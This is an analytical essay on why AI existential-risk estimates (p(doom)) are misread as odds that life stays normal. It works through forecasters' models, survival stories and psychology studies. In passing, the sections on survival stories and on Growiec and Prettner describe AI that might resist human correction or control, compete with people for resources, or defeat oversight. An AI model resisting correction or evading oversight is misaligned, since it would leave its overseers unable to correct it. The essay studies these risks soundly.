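# Why AI risk estimates get misread as odds of business as usual

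## What an AI risk estimate states and what it leaves out

An AI risk estimate is a statement such as "there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within ten years". Researchers now make such statements in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at the AI company Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, as Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). A 10% estimate does not specify what happens in the other 90%, which covers every future in which AI has not killed everyone by the deadline, including futures in which it has cured most diseases, taken most jobs, or made some dictatorship impossible to overthrow. A listener could easily suppose that the 90% is the chance that life goes on much as it does now.

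The 10% is a subjective probability, which measures how strongly one person believes something given what that person knows. An actuary can work out the chance of a house fire from past fires, but there is no record of earlier civilisations that built advanced AI, so the estimate rests on judgement. People who discuss AI risk call it p(doom), where "p" stands for probability and "doom" for an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparably severe and permanent loss of humanity's prospects or control.

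Such estimates are rough. In the discussion under Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, one reader complained that they are accurate to within a factor of ten at best, so almost any estimate covers everything from negligible to near-certain. Another replied that probability does not scale that way. If the factor of ten applies to the odds, an estimate of 10%, or odds of 1:9, covers odds from 1:90 to 10:9, which is still a wide range, from about 1% to about 50%. The remaining probability is equally uncertain, ranging from about 50% to about 99%.

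In probability theory, the complement of an event is everything that could happen instead, and its probability is one minus that of the event. The futures that are not doom are harder to list than the faces of a die that are not a six, and which futures belong on the list depends on how the speaker defined doom. The speaker has to specify which outcome counts, by what date, and whether the figure assumes that someone builds advanced AI.

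### Outcome, period and condition

People often don't specify these things when they give an estimate, which is the first complaint in King's essay. Some people, he writes, use p(doom) for the chance that AI kills us within five to ten years, and others for the chance that it does so within 80 to 200 years. Others mean the chance that, if AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine that matches people across most intellectual work) arrives, we die shortly afterward, or the same chance for superintelligence, which far exceeds people. The podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means the chance that AI kills us at any time in the indefinite future, and many people also include nuclear war and climate change. Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)*, a chart of published estimates, has the same problem, because the people on it were answering at least four different questions, ranging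 from whether AI will kill everyone to whether things will go very badly.

People can mean different outcomes by "doom." One of King's readers imagined a conversation in which Alice gives a p(doom) of 90%, by which she means the chance that humans lose control of their future, whether or not they die. Bob gives 5%. He also thinks that humans will almost certainly lose control, but he considers that worth accepting and counts only AI killing everyone as doom. The two expect nearly the same future. Someone who subtracts Bob's answer from 100% gets a reassuring 95%, but Bob expects humans to lose control in nearly all of those cases.

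Actual forecasts can leave permanent disasters out of the headline figure. In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander (2026) gives a 20% chance that the first AIs to pass the "point of no return" will want to eliminate humanity. After that point, people could no longer stop an AI that wanted to do so. If those AIs do not eliminate humanity, he gives a 30% chance that human potential is permanently curtailed anyway, because the AIs are partly misaligned or serve an abhorrent regime, or because of a war or an engineered plague along the way. Thirty per cent of the remaining 80% is 24 percentage points. Alexander uses only the 20% as his p(doom), so a listener who hears just that figure will count those 24 points as "no doom". Including them would raise his p(doom) to 44%.

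Counting only one cause of catastrophe has a similar effect. The LessWrong essay *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* puts p(doom) at 2.6%, defined as the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone. It also estimates about an 8% chance that AI will cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways in the near future. If someone quotes only the 2.6%, the remaining 97.4% includes this other risk, which is about three times as large.

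By contrast, the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe very broadly, as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. A reader of King's pointed out that such definitions may cover a future in which humanity never expands beyond the solar system. A comfortable world that stayed as it is forever could then count as doom, so its probability would be part of the risk estimate rather than the remainder.

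If a forecaster gives a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within ten years, the other 90% includes worlds where AI kills everyone in the eleventh. The length of the period also affects how many of the surviving worlds have AGI. Alexander defines AGI as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 50% chance of existing by 2034 and 75% by 2045. By that forecast, worlds without AGI would make up much more of the remaining 90% for a ten-year estimate made in 2026 than for an estimate covering the whole century.

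An estimate may also be conditional, meaning that it gives the probability of one thing on the assumption that another is true. Someone who gives AGI an even chance of arriving this century, and thinks it would then carry a 20% risk of extinction, can truthfully answer either "20%" (the conditional risk) or "10%" (the unconditional one). The 90% left by the unconditional answer includes the cases in which nobody builds AGI, where daily life has the best chance of staying recognisable. The conditional answer leaves 80% and excludes those cases, so reading that 80% as the odds of ordinary life is the larger mistake, even though the number is smaller.

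Forecasters may also assume a certain level of effort to prevent the catastrophe. Alexander estimates 20% given the effort that companies now put into safety, but would say 50% if they did only what ordinary commercial incentives encourage.

King also objects to the term p(doom) for other reasons. He thinks that explicit probabilities put off a general audience, that opponents dismiss them as invented, and that p(doom) has become a sign of belonging among people worried about AI and an easy target for everyone else. He calls all this speculation, based on arguments on Twitter. He advises naming the exact event when talking to people who understand probability, and using ordinary language ("It's risky") with those who don't. Naming the event would clear up most of the confusions above, but "it's risky" tells people no more than "10%" does about the futures without a disaster.

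### Transformative AI and two meanings of business as usual

Describing those futures requires terms for how much AI changes the world. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016), writing for the funder Open Philanthropy, introduced the term "transformative AI" for AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Whether AI qualifies depends on its effect on society, which may be good or bad, and not on what it can do in a laboratory.

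What counts as transformative AI is unclear. Karnofsky's colleague Luke Muehlhauser reported in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it, and understandably so. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compared four definitions and found all of them somewhat ambiguous, because they leave open what would count as a radical change in welfare, wealth or power. Two forecasters could therefore picture the same future and disagree about whether it includes transformative AI.

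An AI catastrophe could happen without AI first transforming the world. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that malicious people could use AI to design new bioweapons even if it never automated much human labour.

Here, "business as usual" means a world that AI has not changed much more than an ordinary technology would. Such a world may still have new gadgets, new jobs and a few vanished trades, as the world did after the mobile phone arrived.

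Policy writers use "business as usual" differently. The 2022 *Glossary* of the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, defines a business-as-usual scenario as one with no policies beyond those already in place, in which society and the economy follow recent trends. With AI, a future can fit this definition without being one in which life stays familiar. If governments add no new rules and companies keep building stronger systems at the present rate, that is business as usual in the policy sense, but it may change the world more than any other course would. A strict international ban on advanced AI would be a drastic new policy, yet it might keep daily life closer to what it is now.

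Allwood, Bosetti and colleagues (2014) noted in *Glossary, Acronyms and Chemical Symbols* that the phrase "business as usual" had fallen out of favour among climate researchers because the idea is "hard to fathom" in century-long projections. The same doubt applies to any century-long AI estimate, whatever AI turns out to do.

### Why an asteroid is a poor model

For some dangers, the chance that the event won't happen is also the chance of business as usual. On 27 December 2024, a telescope in Chile detected 2024 YR4, an asteroid between 40 and 90 metres wide. Astronomers worked out the range of orbits that fitted their observations and took the share that hit the Earth on 22 December 2032 as the probability of an impact. It peaked at 2.8% on 18 February 2025. New observations halved it the next day and cut it to 0.001% within a week, according to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses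 significant impact risk* (2025). NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* gave 0.004% and reported no significant chance of an impact for the next century.

An impact would have devastated only one region, so the asteroid was never a threat to humanity. Even when the estimated chance of impact peaked, everyone knew that the other 97.2% meant the asteroid would fly past and leave the Earth as it was. (NASA still gave a 1.7% chance that it would hit the Moon.) AI differs because, even if it causes no catastrophe, it could still change the world, for example by curing cancer or abolishing office work.

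AI differs from an asteroid because the system that might cause the catastrophe would change the world even if the catastrophe did not happen. A system able to defeat every human attempt to stop it could presumably also do a great deal of science, business and government. If people survive its arrival, they will live in a world that has it. The probability left over from an AI risk estimate also covers worlds more like those an asteroid misses, where the dangerous systems never arrive because progress stalls or governments halt it. The headline number does not show how that probability divides between the two kinds of survival.

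Many comparisons used for AI risk, like the asteroid, imply that life will continue as before if catastrophe is avoided. Axios asked its readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. This conveys how alarming a 10% risk is, but it also suggests that the alternative is an ordinary flight. Russian roulette has the same problem, because a player who hits an empty chamber is where he was before. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, rejects that comparison for this reason, among others, and instead uses risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. The patient may die during the operation, but one who survives gets a different and longer life, and declining the surgery is not safe either.

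Bostrom's simplest model shows that the same risk estimate can support opposite decisions, depending on what success would bring. He supposes that people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence, and 1,400 if it arrives safely and medicine stops ageing. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone at once, launching raises average life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any x below about 97%. If success adds only 20 years, the limit falls to about 33%. If success adds none, no risk is worth taking on this measure. The model counts only the life expectancy of people now alive, not future generations. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that the surgery line reads as a plain fact when it holds only under the paper's unusual assumptions. That is a fair complaint about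 the policy conclusion, but it does not affect the arithmetic, or the point that a person cannot weigh a risk without some view of what happens if it is avoided.

### The status-quo reading and its opposite

In the status-quo reading, a listener assumes that life will carry on much as it does now unless there is a catastrophe, and so hears "10% doom" as "90% normal". The claim that people read estimates this way is a hypothesis. The appeal of the aeroplane comparison makes it plausible, but a listener might equally make no assumption about the other 90%, or realise that it includes a mixture of outcomes. The reading is roughly right if the forecaster expects AI to have modest effects apart from a small chance of disaster, but it is an error if the forecaster does not expect life to stay normal.

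*A Medium Scenario* (2025) labels futures "low" if new AI has little effect, "medium" if it has large effects short of superintelligence, and "high" if superintelligence brings dystopia, utopia or extinction. An extinction estimate covers only one of the high outcomes. Readers who take the remaining probability as the odds of business as usual are counting medium futures, dystopia and utopia as low futures.

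Some people who think a lot about AI make the opposite error and treat everything short of doom as utopia. *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction*, an essay on a personal website, describes a simplified story common on LessWrong, in which someone builds an incredibly powerful AI and everyone dies if it lacks the right values, while the result is close to paradise if it has them. In that story, most of the probability falls on very good or very bad futures. The essay puts most of the probability between those extremes, with the future a compromise among many parties, as the present is, but in a world that weaker AIs have already changed fundamentally. William MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, also does not equate survival with success, and titles one of his essays "No Easy Eutopia".

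Alexander puts p(doom) at 20% and is far from expecting business as usual, but he doesn't assume the other 80% is all utopia. He gives only a 40% chance that the world of 2100 looks like utopia to the people living in it, and a 20% chance that it would also look like utopia to us.

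## How much room a risk estimate leaves for an unchanged world

Two people can give the same chance of catastrophe and still disagree about how likely life is to stay much as it is now, because they disagree about how likely transformative AI is. Life can't stay much the same if AI changes society as much as the industrial revolution did. The chance of business as usual can therefore be no higher than the chance that transformative AI doesn't arrive.

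Let T be the arrival of transformative AI within the period the estimate covers, D an existential catastrophe caused by AI in that period, and B business as usual. P(D) is the probability of D, and P(D|T) is the probability of D if T happens. Assume for now that only transformative AI can cause the catastrophe, so D never happens without T. Assume also that a world with transformative AI is not business as usual, so B never happens with T.

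A catastrophe then takes two steps. Transformative AI has to arrive, and it has to go disastrously wrong:

P(D) = P(T) × P(D|T)

Dividing both sides by P(D|T) gives the chance of transformative AI that the forecaster must have in mind:

P(T) = P(D) ÷ P(D|T)

Business as usual can happen only in worlds without T, and those have a total probability of 1 − P(T). Therefore:

P(B) ≤ 1 − P(D) ÷ P(D|T)

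The true figure may be lower than this limit, because in some cases without T, AI still changes the world a good deal, though less than the industrial revolution did.

### Two people who both say 10%

Suppose Carol thinks transformative AI has an 80% chance of arriving this century, and a 12.5% chance of ending in catastrophe if it does. Dan thinks it has a 20% chance of arriving, and a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe if it does. Carol and Dan have the same p(doom), since 80% × 12.5% and 20% × 50% both equal 10%.

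Carol puts 70% on AI transforming the world and people surviving, which leaves at most 20% for business as usual. Dan puts only 10% on that outcome, which leaves up to 80%. A listener who takes their shared 10% risk estimate to mean a 90% chance of business as usual overstates Dan's probability of it by at least 10 percentage points and Carol's by at least 70.

Other pairs of beliefs also produce a 10% estimate:

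| Chance of catastrophe if transformative AI arrives | Chance that it arrives | Business as usual, at most | Transformed world that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| 12.5% (Carol) | 80% | 20% | 70% |
| 20% | 50% | 50% | 40% |
| 50% (Dan) | 20% | 80% | 10% |
| 100% | 10% | 90% | 0% |

The status-quo reading can be exactly right only in the last row, for someone who is certain that transformative AI would end in catastrophe and fairly confident that it won't arrive. It is odd to hold both beliefs. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, come close to holding the first, but they think companies are on course to build such AI, which is why they are calling for a worldwide ban.

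Some estimates are conditional on advanced AI, as are answers to an AI Impacts survey question about high-level machine intelligence. If the condition is transformative AI, the estimate is P(D|T) itself. Carol's would be 12.5%, and the other 87.5% would all be transformed worlds in which people survive, which leaves no room for business as usual. (Strictly, machines able to do every job could exist without anybody using them much, so a question that assumes only the machines leaves a sliver of room for ordinary life.)

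Two economists have worked out a more detailed version of this calculation. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask whether transformative AI arrives (with probability p1), whether it takes over the most important decisions (p2), and whether its goals then conflict with human flourishing (p3). If they don't, the economists ask whether the AI would resist correction when its goals later turned out to be wrong (p4). Catastrophe can come from bad goals at the start or from good goals that go wrong and cannot be fixed:

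p(doom) = p1 × p2 × p3 + p1 × p2 × (1 − p3) × p4

They call the future without transformative AI "more of the same", and its probability is 1 − p1. To show how different beliefs can lead to the same p(doom), they chose values that roughly reproduce well-known people's published estimates. Setting all four probabilities to 50% gives 19%, close to the 20% estimate of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Setting p1 to 100%, p2 and p3 to 30% and p4 to 50% gives 20%, within the range given by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. The two results are almost equal, but the first set leaves a 50% chance of more of the same and the second leaves none.

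Even a tiny p(doom) doesn't mean ordinary life is likely to continue. For Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who puts the risk below 0.01%, Growiec and Prettner chose a p1 of 50% and set the other three probabilities to 1%. Those numbers make catastrophe nearly impossible but give ordinary life at most a 50% chance. Growiec and Prettner made up all four probabilities and warn readers not to attribute such values to the people named. As far as they know, nobody has asked experts for the four probabilities separately.

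### Weaker AI, and degrees of transformation

The assumption that D needs T may be false, since people could use fairly limited AI to design bioweapons. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) argues that AI could threaten humanity's existence without being superintelligent, general or even as capable as a human. Bostrom worries that systems just short of AGI could fill the sky with autonomous drones or raise the stakes between great powers enough to start a war.

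The assumption holds in some of these cases. Fairly stupid AI that ran most of the world's armies and factories would still be transformative. But the assumption fails if AI helps someone release a plague before it has changed much else.

Suppose that two of Carol's ten percentage points come from cases like that. Transformative AI then accounts for only eight. If she still thinks that it would carry a 12.5% risk, she must give it a 64% chance of arriving, since 8 ÷ 12.5 is 0.64. Subtracting that 64%, and the 2% for catastrophes from weaker AI, leaves at most 34% for business as usual, where before she had 20%. The same change raises Dan's limit only from 80% to 82%. Writing q for the chance of a catastrophe without transformative AI, the general limit is:

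P(B) ≤ 1 − q − (P(D) − q) ÷ P(D|T)

Carol's limit moves more because she thinks transformative AI is usually survivable. She needs eight points of probability on transformative AI to account for each point of catastrophe, so attributing one point of catastrophe to weaker AI instead leaves seven more points for other futures.

One could also keep the assumption by counting an AI-made plague that ended civilisation as a transformation. D would then always involve T, but P(D|T) would have to include the plagues, and Carol's limit would again be 34%.

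B excludes T by definition, but T is a matter of degree, and the upper limit on B depends on where people draw the line. Growiec and Prettner require machines that can do every economically valuable task better than people. A world in which machines did 70% of all jobs would not qualify, though nobody would call it business as usual. Carol might give AI that strong a 50% chance and a change on the scale of the industrial revolution an 80% chance. If every catastrophe she foresees involves the stronger kind of AI, the upper limit on business as usual is 50% by the strict definition and 20% by the looser one. Both limits are correct, but the strict one is less informative because 30 of its 50 points cover worlds that AI has changed as much as steam and electricity did.

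Lowering the bar further, say to a change the size of the internet, would tighten the limit again. If the bar were just above what an ordinary technology does, the probability of business as usual would be whatever remained after subtracting T and any catastrophes that happen without T.

These numbers have to come from one person and refer to the same period. Combining one group's average p(doom) with another group's average P(D|T) could produce a limit that nobody in either group would accept.

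### Four ways to survive

*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, sets out how humanity might avoid an AI catastrophe, whereas most arguments about AI risk describe how one would happen. The paper starts from an argument with two premises: AI will become extremely powerful, and if it does, it will destroy humanity. If humanity survives, at least one premise must be false, and the paper identifies two main ways each could be false.

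"AI Survival Stories" describes four ways humanity might survive. AI might never become extremely powerful, meaning able to threaten humanity's survival, because the science is too hard (a technical plateau) or because humanity bans the research (a cultural plateau). If AI does become extremely powerful, people might survive because its goals give it no reason to destroy them (alignment), or because people can reliably detect and disable any system that would (oversight). Destruction here includes extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. It does not include AI governing humanity while leaving people free in their private lives, so a world under AI rule can count as survival.

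They see serious problems with each story:

- **Technical plateau.** AI may be able to improve itself, and it might not need to exceed human intelligence anyway if millions of human-level systems ran much of the economy and many weapons. Current methods may fail to produce good planners, or run short of human-written data to learn from, but the philosophers think this bears more on the next few decades than on the next few thousand years, which is the period they consider.
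- **Cultural plateau.** Countries and companies are in a race, each expecting large rewards and bearing only part of the risk. The philosophers think that a frightening accident is one of the likelier ways to get a ban.
- **Alignment.** AI wouldn't need to love humanity, only to have no wish to destroy it. But it would compete with people for energy and materials, and might resist their attempts to control it. If a system did leave people alone by flying off into space, companies would go back to work on one that was more useful.
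- **Oversight.** Safety methods depend on fallible people and equipment, and small risks add up. A 0.1% chance of disaster each year comes to about 63% over a thousand years.

To estimate p(doom), they treat the stories as four layers of protection. They take the chance that each layer fails, assuming that the earlier ones have failed, and multiply. If each has a 50% chance of working, the chance of destruction is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%. They calculate the result for several imaginary forecasters, and the same multiplication shows how much of each forecaster's survival comes from the plateaus:

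| Imaginary forecaster | AI never becomes extremely powerful | It does, and humanity survives | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist (each layer 90% likely to work) | 99% | 0.99% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist (each 50%) | 75% | 18.75% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan (10%, 20%, 50%, 40%) | 28% | 50.4% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan (5%, 30%, 20%, 10%) | 33.5% | 18.6% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist (each 10%) | 19% | 15.4% | 65.6% |

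The cultural plateau fan has a p(doom) more than twice as high as the alignment fan's, but also thinks a world without very powerful AI is more likely (33.5% versus 28%). So someone with a higher p(doom) can also give business as usual a higher probability.

Only the two plateau stories are compatible with an unchanged world, because in the alignment and oversight stories humanity survives AI that has already become extremely powerful. But a plateau doesn't guarantee ordinary life. Under a technical plateau, AI could stop just short of being able to destroy humanity and still do most people's jobs. A ban might follow an accident that had itself changed the world. Cappelen and colleagues consider an accident that kills half of humanity, after which the survivors would surely agree to stop. They also consider bans on all machine learning or on programming languages, which would themselves disrupt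 ordinary life. The second column of the table is therefore another upper limit on the chance of an unchanged world.

The philosophers conclude that the chance of destruction is at least about 5%. Someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance still has a 20% chance of extremely powerful AI. To keep the chance of destruction under 5%, they must think humanity has more than a 75% chance of surviving such AI. In the earlier formula, a P(T) of 20% and a P(D|T) of 25% give exactly 5%.

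That 5% may not be reliable. The 80% is itself a guess, and the even-odds calculation depends on how many layers one counts. With three instead of four, 6.25% would become 12.5%. The layers also cover thousands of years, so the results don't apply to a ten-year estimate, because a technical plateau or a temporary ban would be much easier to sustain for a decade. The division into stories is more useful than the numbers, since anyone who expects survival has to say which kind they expect.

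### Accepting a risk for the sake of what survival brings

The kind of survival matters for deciding whether to build advanced AI at all. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Stanford economist Charles Jones uses two simple models to ask how large a risk of extinction a society should accept in return for the benefits AI would bring if it went well.

In the second and richer model, society decides once whether to use AI. If it doesn't, consumption grows by 2% a year, and 1% of people die each year, which corresponds to a life expectancy of 100. If it does, there is a probability δ that everyone dies at once. Otherwise growth rises to 10% a year, and in some versions people also live longer. A planner adds up everyone's wellbeing over time, counting later years for less, and writes U(no AI) for the total without AI and U(AI) for the total if AI goes well. Using AI is worthwhile as long as (1 − δ)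 × U(AI) is greater than U(no AI). The largest acceptable risk is therefore:

δ* = 1 − U(no AI) ÷ U(AI)

To compare money with lives, Jones assumes that a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or six times what an average person consumes in a year. The results also depend heavily on a parameter called γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, without limit. When γ is 2 or more, wellbeing has a ceiling that even infinite wealth cannot raise. The largest acceptable risks are as follows, with a top row that comes straight from the formula:

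| What AI brings if it goes well | γ just above 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the status quo | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93.4% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth, and half as many deaths each year | 57.2% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption, and half as many deaths each year | 95.1% | 30.4% | 26.9% |

If γ is 2 or 3, people who are already fairly well off gain little from more wealth, so they shouldn't risk much for it. Longer life can justify more risk because extinction also takes away years of life. With γ at 2, halving the death rate doubles life expectancy to 200 years and raises the acceptable risk from 4.9% to 29%.

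The top row shows what the status-quo reading implies. If surviving AI only meant carrying on as before, U(AI) would equal U(no AI), the fraction in the formula would be 1, and no risk would be worth taking. A person who hears "10% doom" as "90% normal" has good reason to wonder why anyone would build AI. But someone who expects the survivors to live to 200 might reasonably accept the same 10%.

An acceptable extinction risk of 29% assumes that a successful AI future is worth about 1.41 times the status quo. If half the surviving worlds were that good and the other half were only as good as today, the average would be about 1.2 and the acceptable risk about 17%. If enough of them were dictatorships, the average could fall below 1, and using AI would be a mistake even with no chance of extinction.

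The planner is deciding whether to have the technology, so the risk to compare with these limits is P(D|T). Carol's 12.5% is below the 29% limit, so on those assumptions she should favour going ahead. Dan's 50% is above it, so he should be against going ahead. Both have a p(doom) of 10%, and comparing that figure with the limit would lead to the wrong conclusion that Dan should favour going ahead too.

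In Jones's other model, society chooses how long to run AI, and each year of use carries a small extinction risk. If AI brings 10% growth at a 1% annual risk and γ is 1, the best choice is to run it for 40 years, which multiplies consumption by 55 and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, the best choice is four and a half years, which raises consumption by 57% and carries a 4% chance of extinction. If the annual risk is 2%, society should not run AI at all for either value of γ. Jones calls the annual risks "completely made up" and doesn't offer the models as an answer to whether AI should be shut down.

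Jones raises the main objection himself. The model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, because each person faces the same danger either way. Many people think extinction is much worse because nobody would be left to rebuild. On that view, the acceptable risks should be lower.

The model also leaves out the options of waiting and paying for more safety research, which Jones took up in a separate paper in 2025. In *'The AI Dilemma'*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, Tom Houlden extended the model to allow a pause. A correction in August 2025 showed that pausing was the best choice in some cases. Growiec and Prettner object that the danger may not be over once AI has arrived safely, because a system with good goals could go wrong decades later. The planner in their own model would pay a great deal to reduce the risk, and might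 do without transformative AI if the risk could not be brought to zero.

### Comparing the risk with deaths that would happen anyway

Bostrom's case for taking large risks depends less on wealth than on the people who will die without superintelligence. He notes that about 170,000 people die every day, or some 62 million a year, mostly from ageing and disease. A listener who wrongly assumes that survivors would go on living as they do now may also forget that everyone living that way eventually dies.

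The 97% limit from Bostrom's simplest model is a special case of a general rule. Let m0 be the yearly chance of dying before superintelligence and m1 the chance after a successful launch, and let q0 and q1 stand for the quality of life before and after. Launching at once increases quality-adjusted life expectancy if the risk of killing everyone is below:

1 − (q0 × m1) ÷ (q1 × m0)

This has the same form as Jones's formula. If superintelligence doubled the quality of life without lengthening life, the limit would be 50%.

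Most of the paper is about when to launch. Waiting gives researchers time to make the system safer, but people die in the meantime. Suppose a launch today would have a 20% chance of killing everyone, safety work cuts this risk by a tenth each year, and successful superintelligence would bring a life expectancy of 1,400 years. The best delay is then about eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, the best delay is a little over nine years. Very slow safety progress often favours an early launch because waiting reduces the risk so little, and very fast progress also shortens the delay because the work is soon done.

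These delays depend on how much the survivors gain. With the same 20% risk, if superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, Bostrom's formula would give a best delay of nearly 11 years, up from eight months. The best delay grows without limit as the benefit approaches zero, so a person who expects life after superintelligence to be like life today should never launch it.

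If people care less about the distant future, discounting it by 3% a year, Bostrom's eight-month delay becomes two years and seven months. A better quality of life after launch generally makes waiting less attractive. He also thinks that safety work would go fastest once researchers had the finished system to work with, so the best plan in many cases is to develop AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully. He concedes that there may be no single moment of launch, and that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good, for instance by moving the work to less careful countries or into secret military programmes.

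The strongest objection is that Bostrom's paper leaves out future generations. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who otherwise admires much of Bostrom's work, finds this startling from someone who helped found the study of extinction risk. In *Full speed ahead!*, he also doubts that ordinary people would accept anything like these risks in return for a thousand years of life, and complains that Bostrom's paper never mentions asking for their consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

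Bostrom replied to similar criticism on LessWrong by saying that he was exploring one moral perspective and would not endorse it as the correct one, all things considered. Häggström had anticipated this defence and thinks it excuses Bostrom too easily, since policymakers may read the result as advice.

Bostrom's simplest model also has the feature that troubles people about Jones's. According to a footnote, the risk can stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A bargain in which 97% of people today die and the other 3% get 1,400 years each would then just pass the test. Most people would surely reject that bargain, for reasons the formula leaves out.

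Giving more weight to future generations can raise or lower the risk a planner should accept, depending on what the future would be like if humanity survives. Jones tried a version in which the planner gives much more weight to the future and AI brings infinite consumption, with γ at 2. If AI did nothing for life expectancy, the acceptable risk fell from 7.1% to 3.1%, because the planner had more to lose. If AI halved the death rate, the acceptable risk rose from 30.4% to 91.2%, because every later generation would live longer too. The second result depends on the planner hardly discounting the future, and on extinction being no worse than the loss of the life-years it removes.

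## How people fill in an outcome that is not described

Someone who hears only "10%" can't tell whether the speaker thinks like Carol or like Dan, and there seems to be no published experiment on what people in this position assume. Psychologists have studied similar situations, such as how people judge possibilities left out of a list and how they interpret a percentage given without an explanation. The argument that people fill in the status quo relies on analogies with those studies, some of which are much closer than others.

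### A car that won't start

In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed students a fault tree, a branching diagram of the ways something can fail. Theirs covered the reasons a car might not start, with six main branches and a seventh labelled "all other problems". The students estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch. Two other groups did the same task with three of the six main branches missing. The researchers warned these groups that the branches shown probably didn't cover everything, which was why the diagram included "all other problems".

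Deleting the ignition branch from a diagram doesn't make ignition faults any rarer. The students should have moved those failures into "all other problems", but Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, reported that they mostly didn't:

| Cause of the failure | Full tree (93 students) | First pruned tree (29) | Second pruned tree (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | missing |
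| Starting system | 19.5% | missing | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | missing |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | missing | 34.3% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | missing |
| Mischief | 5.1% | missing | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
| Correct share for "all other problems", given the full-tree answers | 7.8% | 46.8% | 61.1% |

People who saw the full tree attributed 39 of every 100 failures to the branches missing from the first pruned tree. In the pruned-tree group, only about six of those 39 were assigned to "all other problems". The rest went to the causes still listed, and the share attributed to batteries rose from 26% to 43%. A second study had the same result, and people who saw a pruned tree also thought a car was less likely to fail at all.

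Professional mechanics, with an average of about 15 years' experience, made the same mistake. Those who saw the first pruned tree gave "all other problems" 21.5%, while the answers of those who saw the full tree implied 44.1%. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics gave the category about half of what they should have and the students gave it less than a third, but the two groups of mechanics had only 29 people combined.

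Suppose a listener knows of three possible futures: AI kills everyone, AI transforms the world and people survive, or life stays much as it is. If nobody mentions the second, the fault-tree result suggests that the listener will shift its probability to the other two. But the forecaster has already set the chance of extinction at 10%, so the listener would have to shift all of that probability to ordinary life.

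The analogy is weaker than it looks because the students gave the extra probability to causes printed in front of them, while someone who hears only an AI risk estimate is offered neither ordinary life nor utopia as an outcome. The experiment gives a reason to expect people to neglect transformed worlds, but the listener still has to think of ordinary life unprompted.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the students' error. People might fail to think of the missing causes (availability), they might be unsure which problems belong under which heading (ambiguity), or they might trust that whoever drew the diagram had included everything important (credibility). A version of the credibility explanation could easily apply to AI. A listener may reason that a forecaster who expected AI to abolish most jobs would have said so. That inference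 is sensible in ordinary conversation, but it goes wrong when an interviewer has asked the forecaster only for a p(doom).

### Support theory and the undivided 90%

The fault-tree result was one of the findings that led Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler to develop a general account of such judgements, which they presented in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description A has some amount of support, s(A), which is how strong the evidence for it seems. When a person judges how likely A is rather than B, and exactly one of them must be true, the answer is:

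P(A, B) = s(A) ÷ [s(A) + s(B)]

In support theory, the probabilities a person gives to two alternatives add up to 1 when exactly one of them must be true. The theory therefore predicts that people who give doom 10% will give "not doom" 90%.

The theory predicts errors when a description covers several possibilities without naming them. For example, people generally find less support for "homicide" than they find in total for homicide by an acquaintance and homicide by a stranger when they judge the two separately. "Not doom" also leaves its possibilities unnamed, and it covers far more of them than "homicide" does.

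Suppose that doom has a support of 1, and that ordinary life, a much better world and a much worse one have a support of 3 each. If someone considers all four separately, doom gets 1 ÷ 10, or 10%. If they lump the other three together as "not doom" and find a support of only 4.5 instead of 9, doom gets 1 ÷ 5.5, or about 18%. Support theory therefore predicts that people working out their own estimate will inflate p(doom) if they lump the alternatives together.

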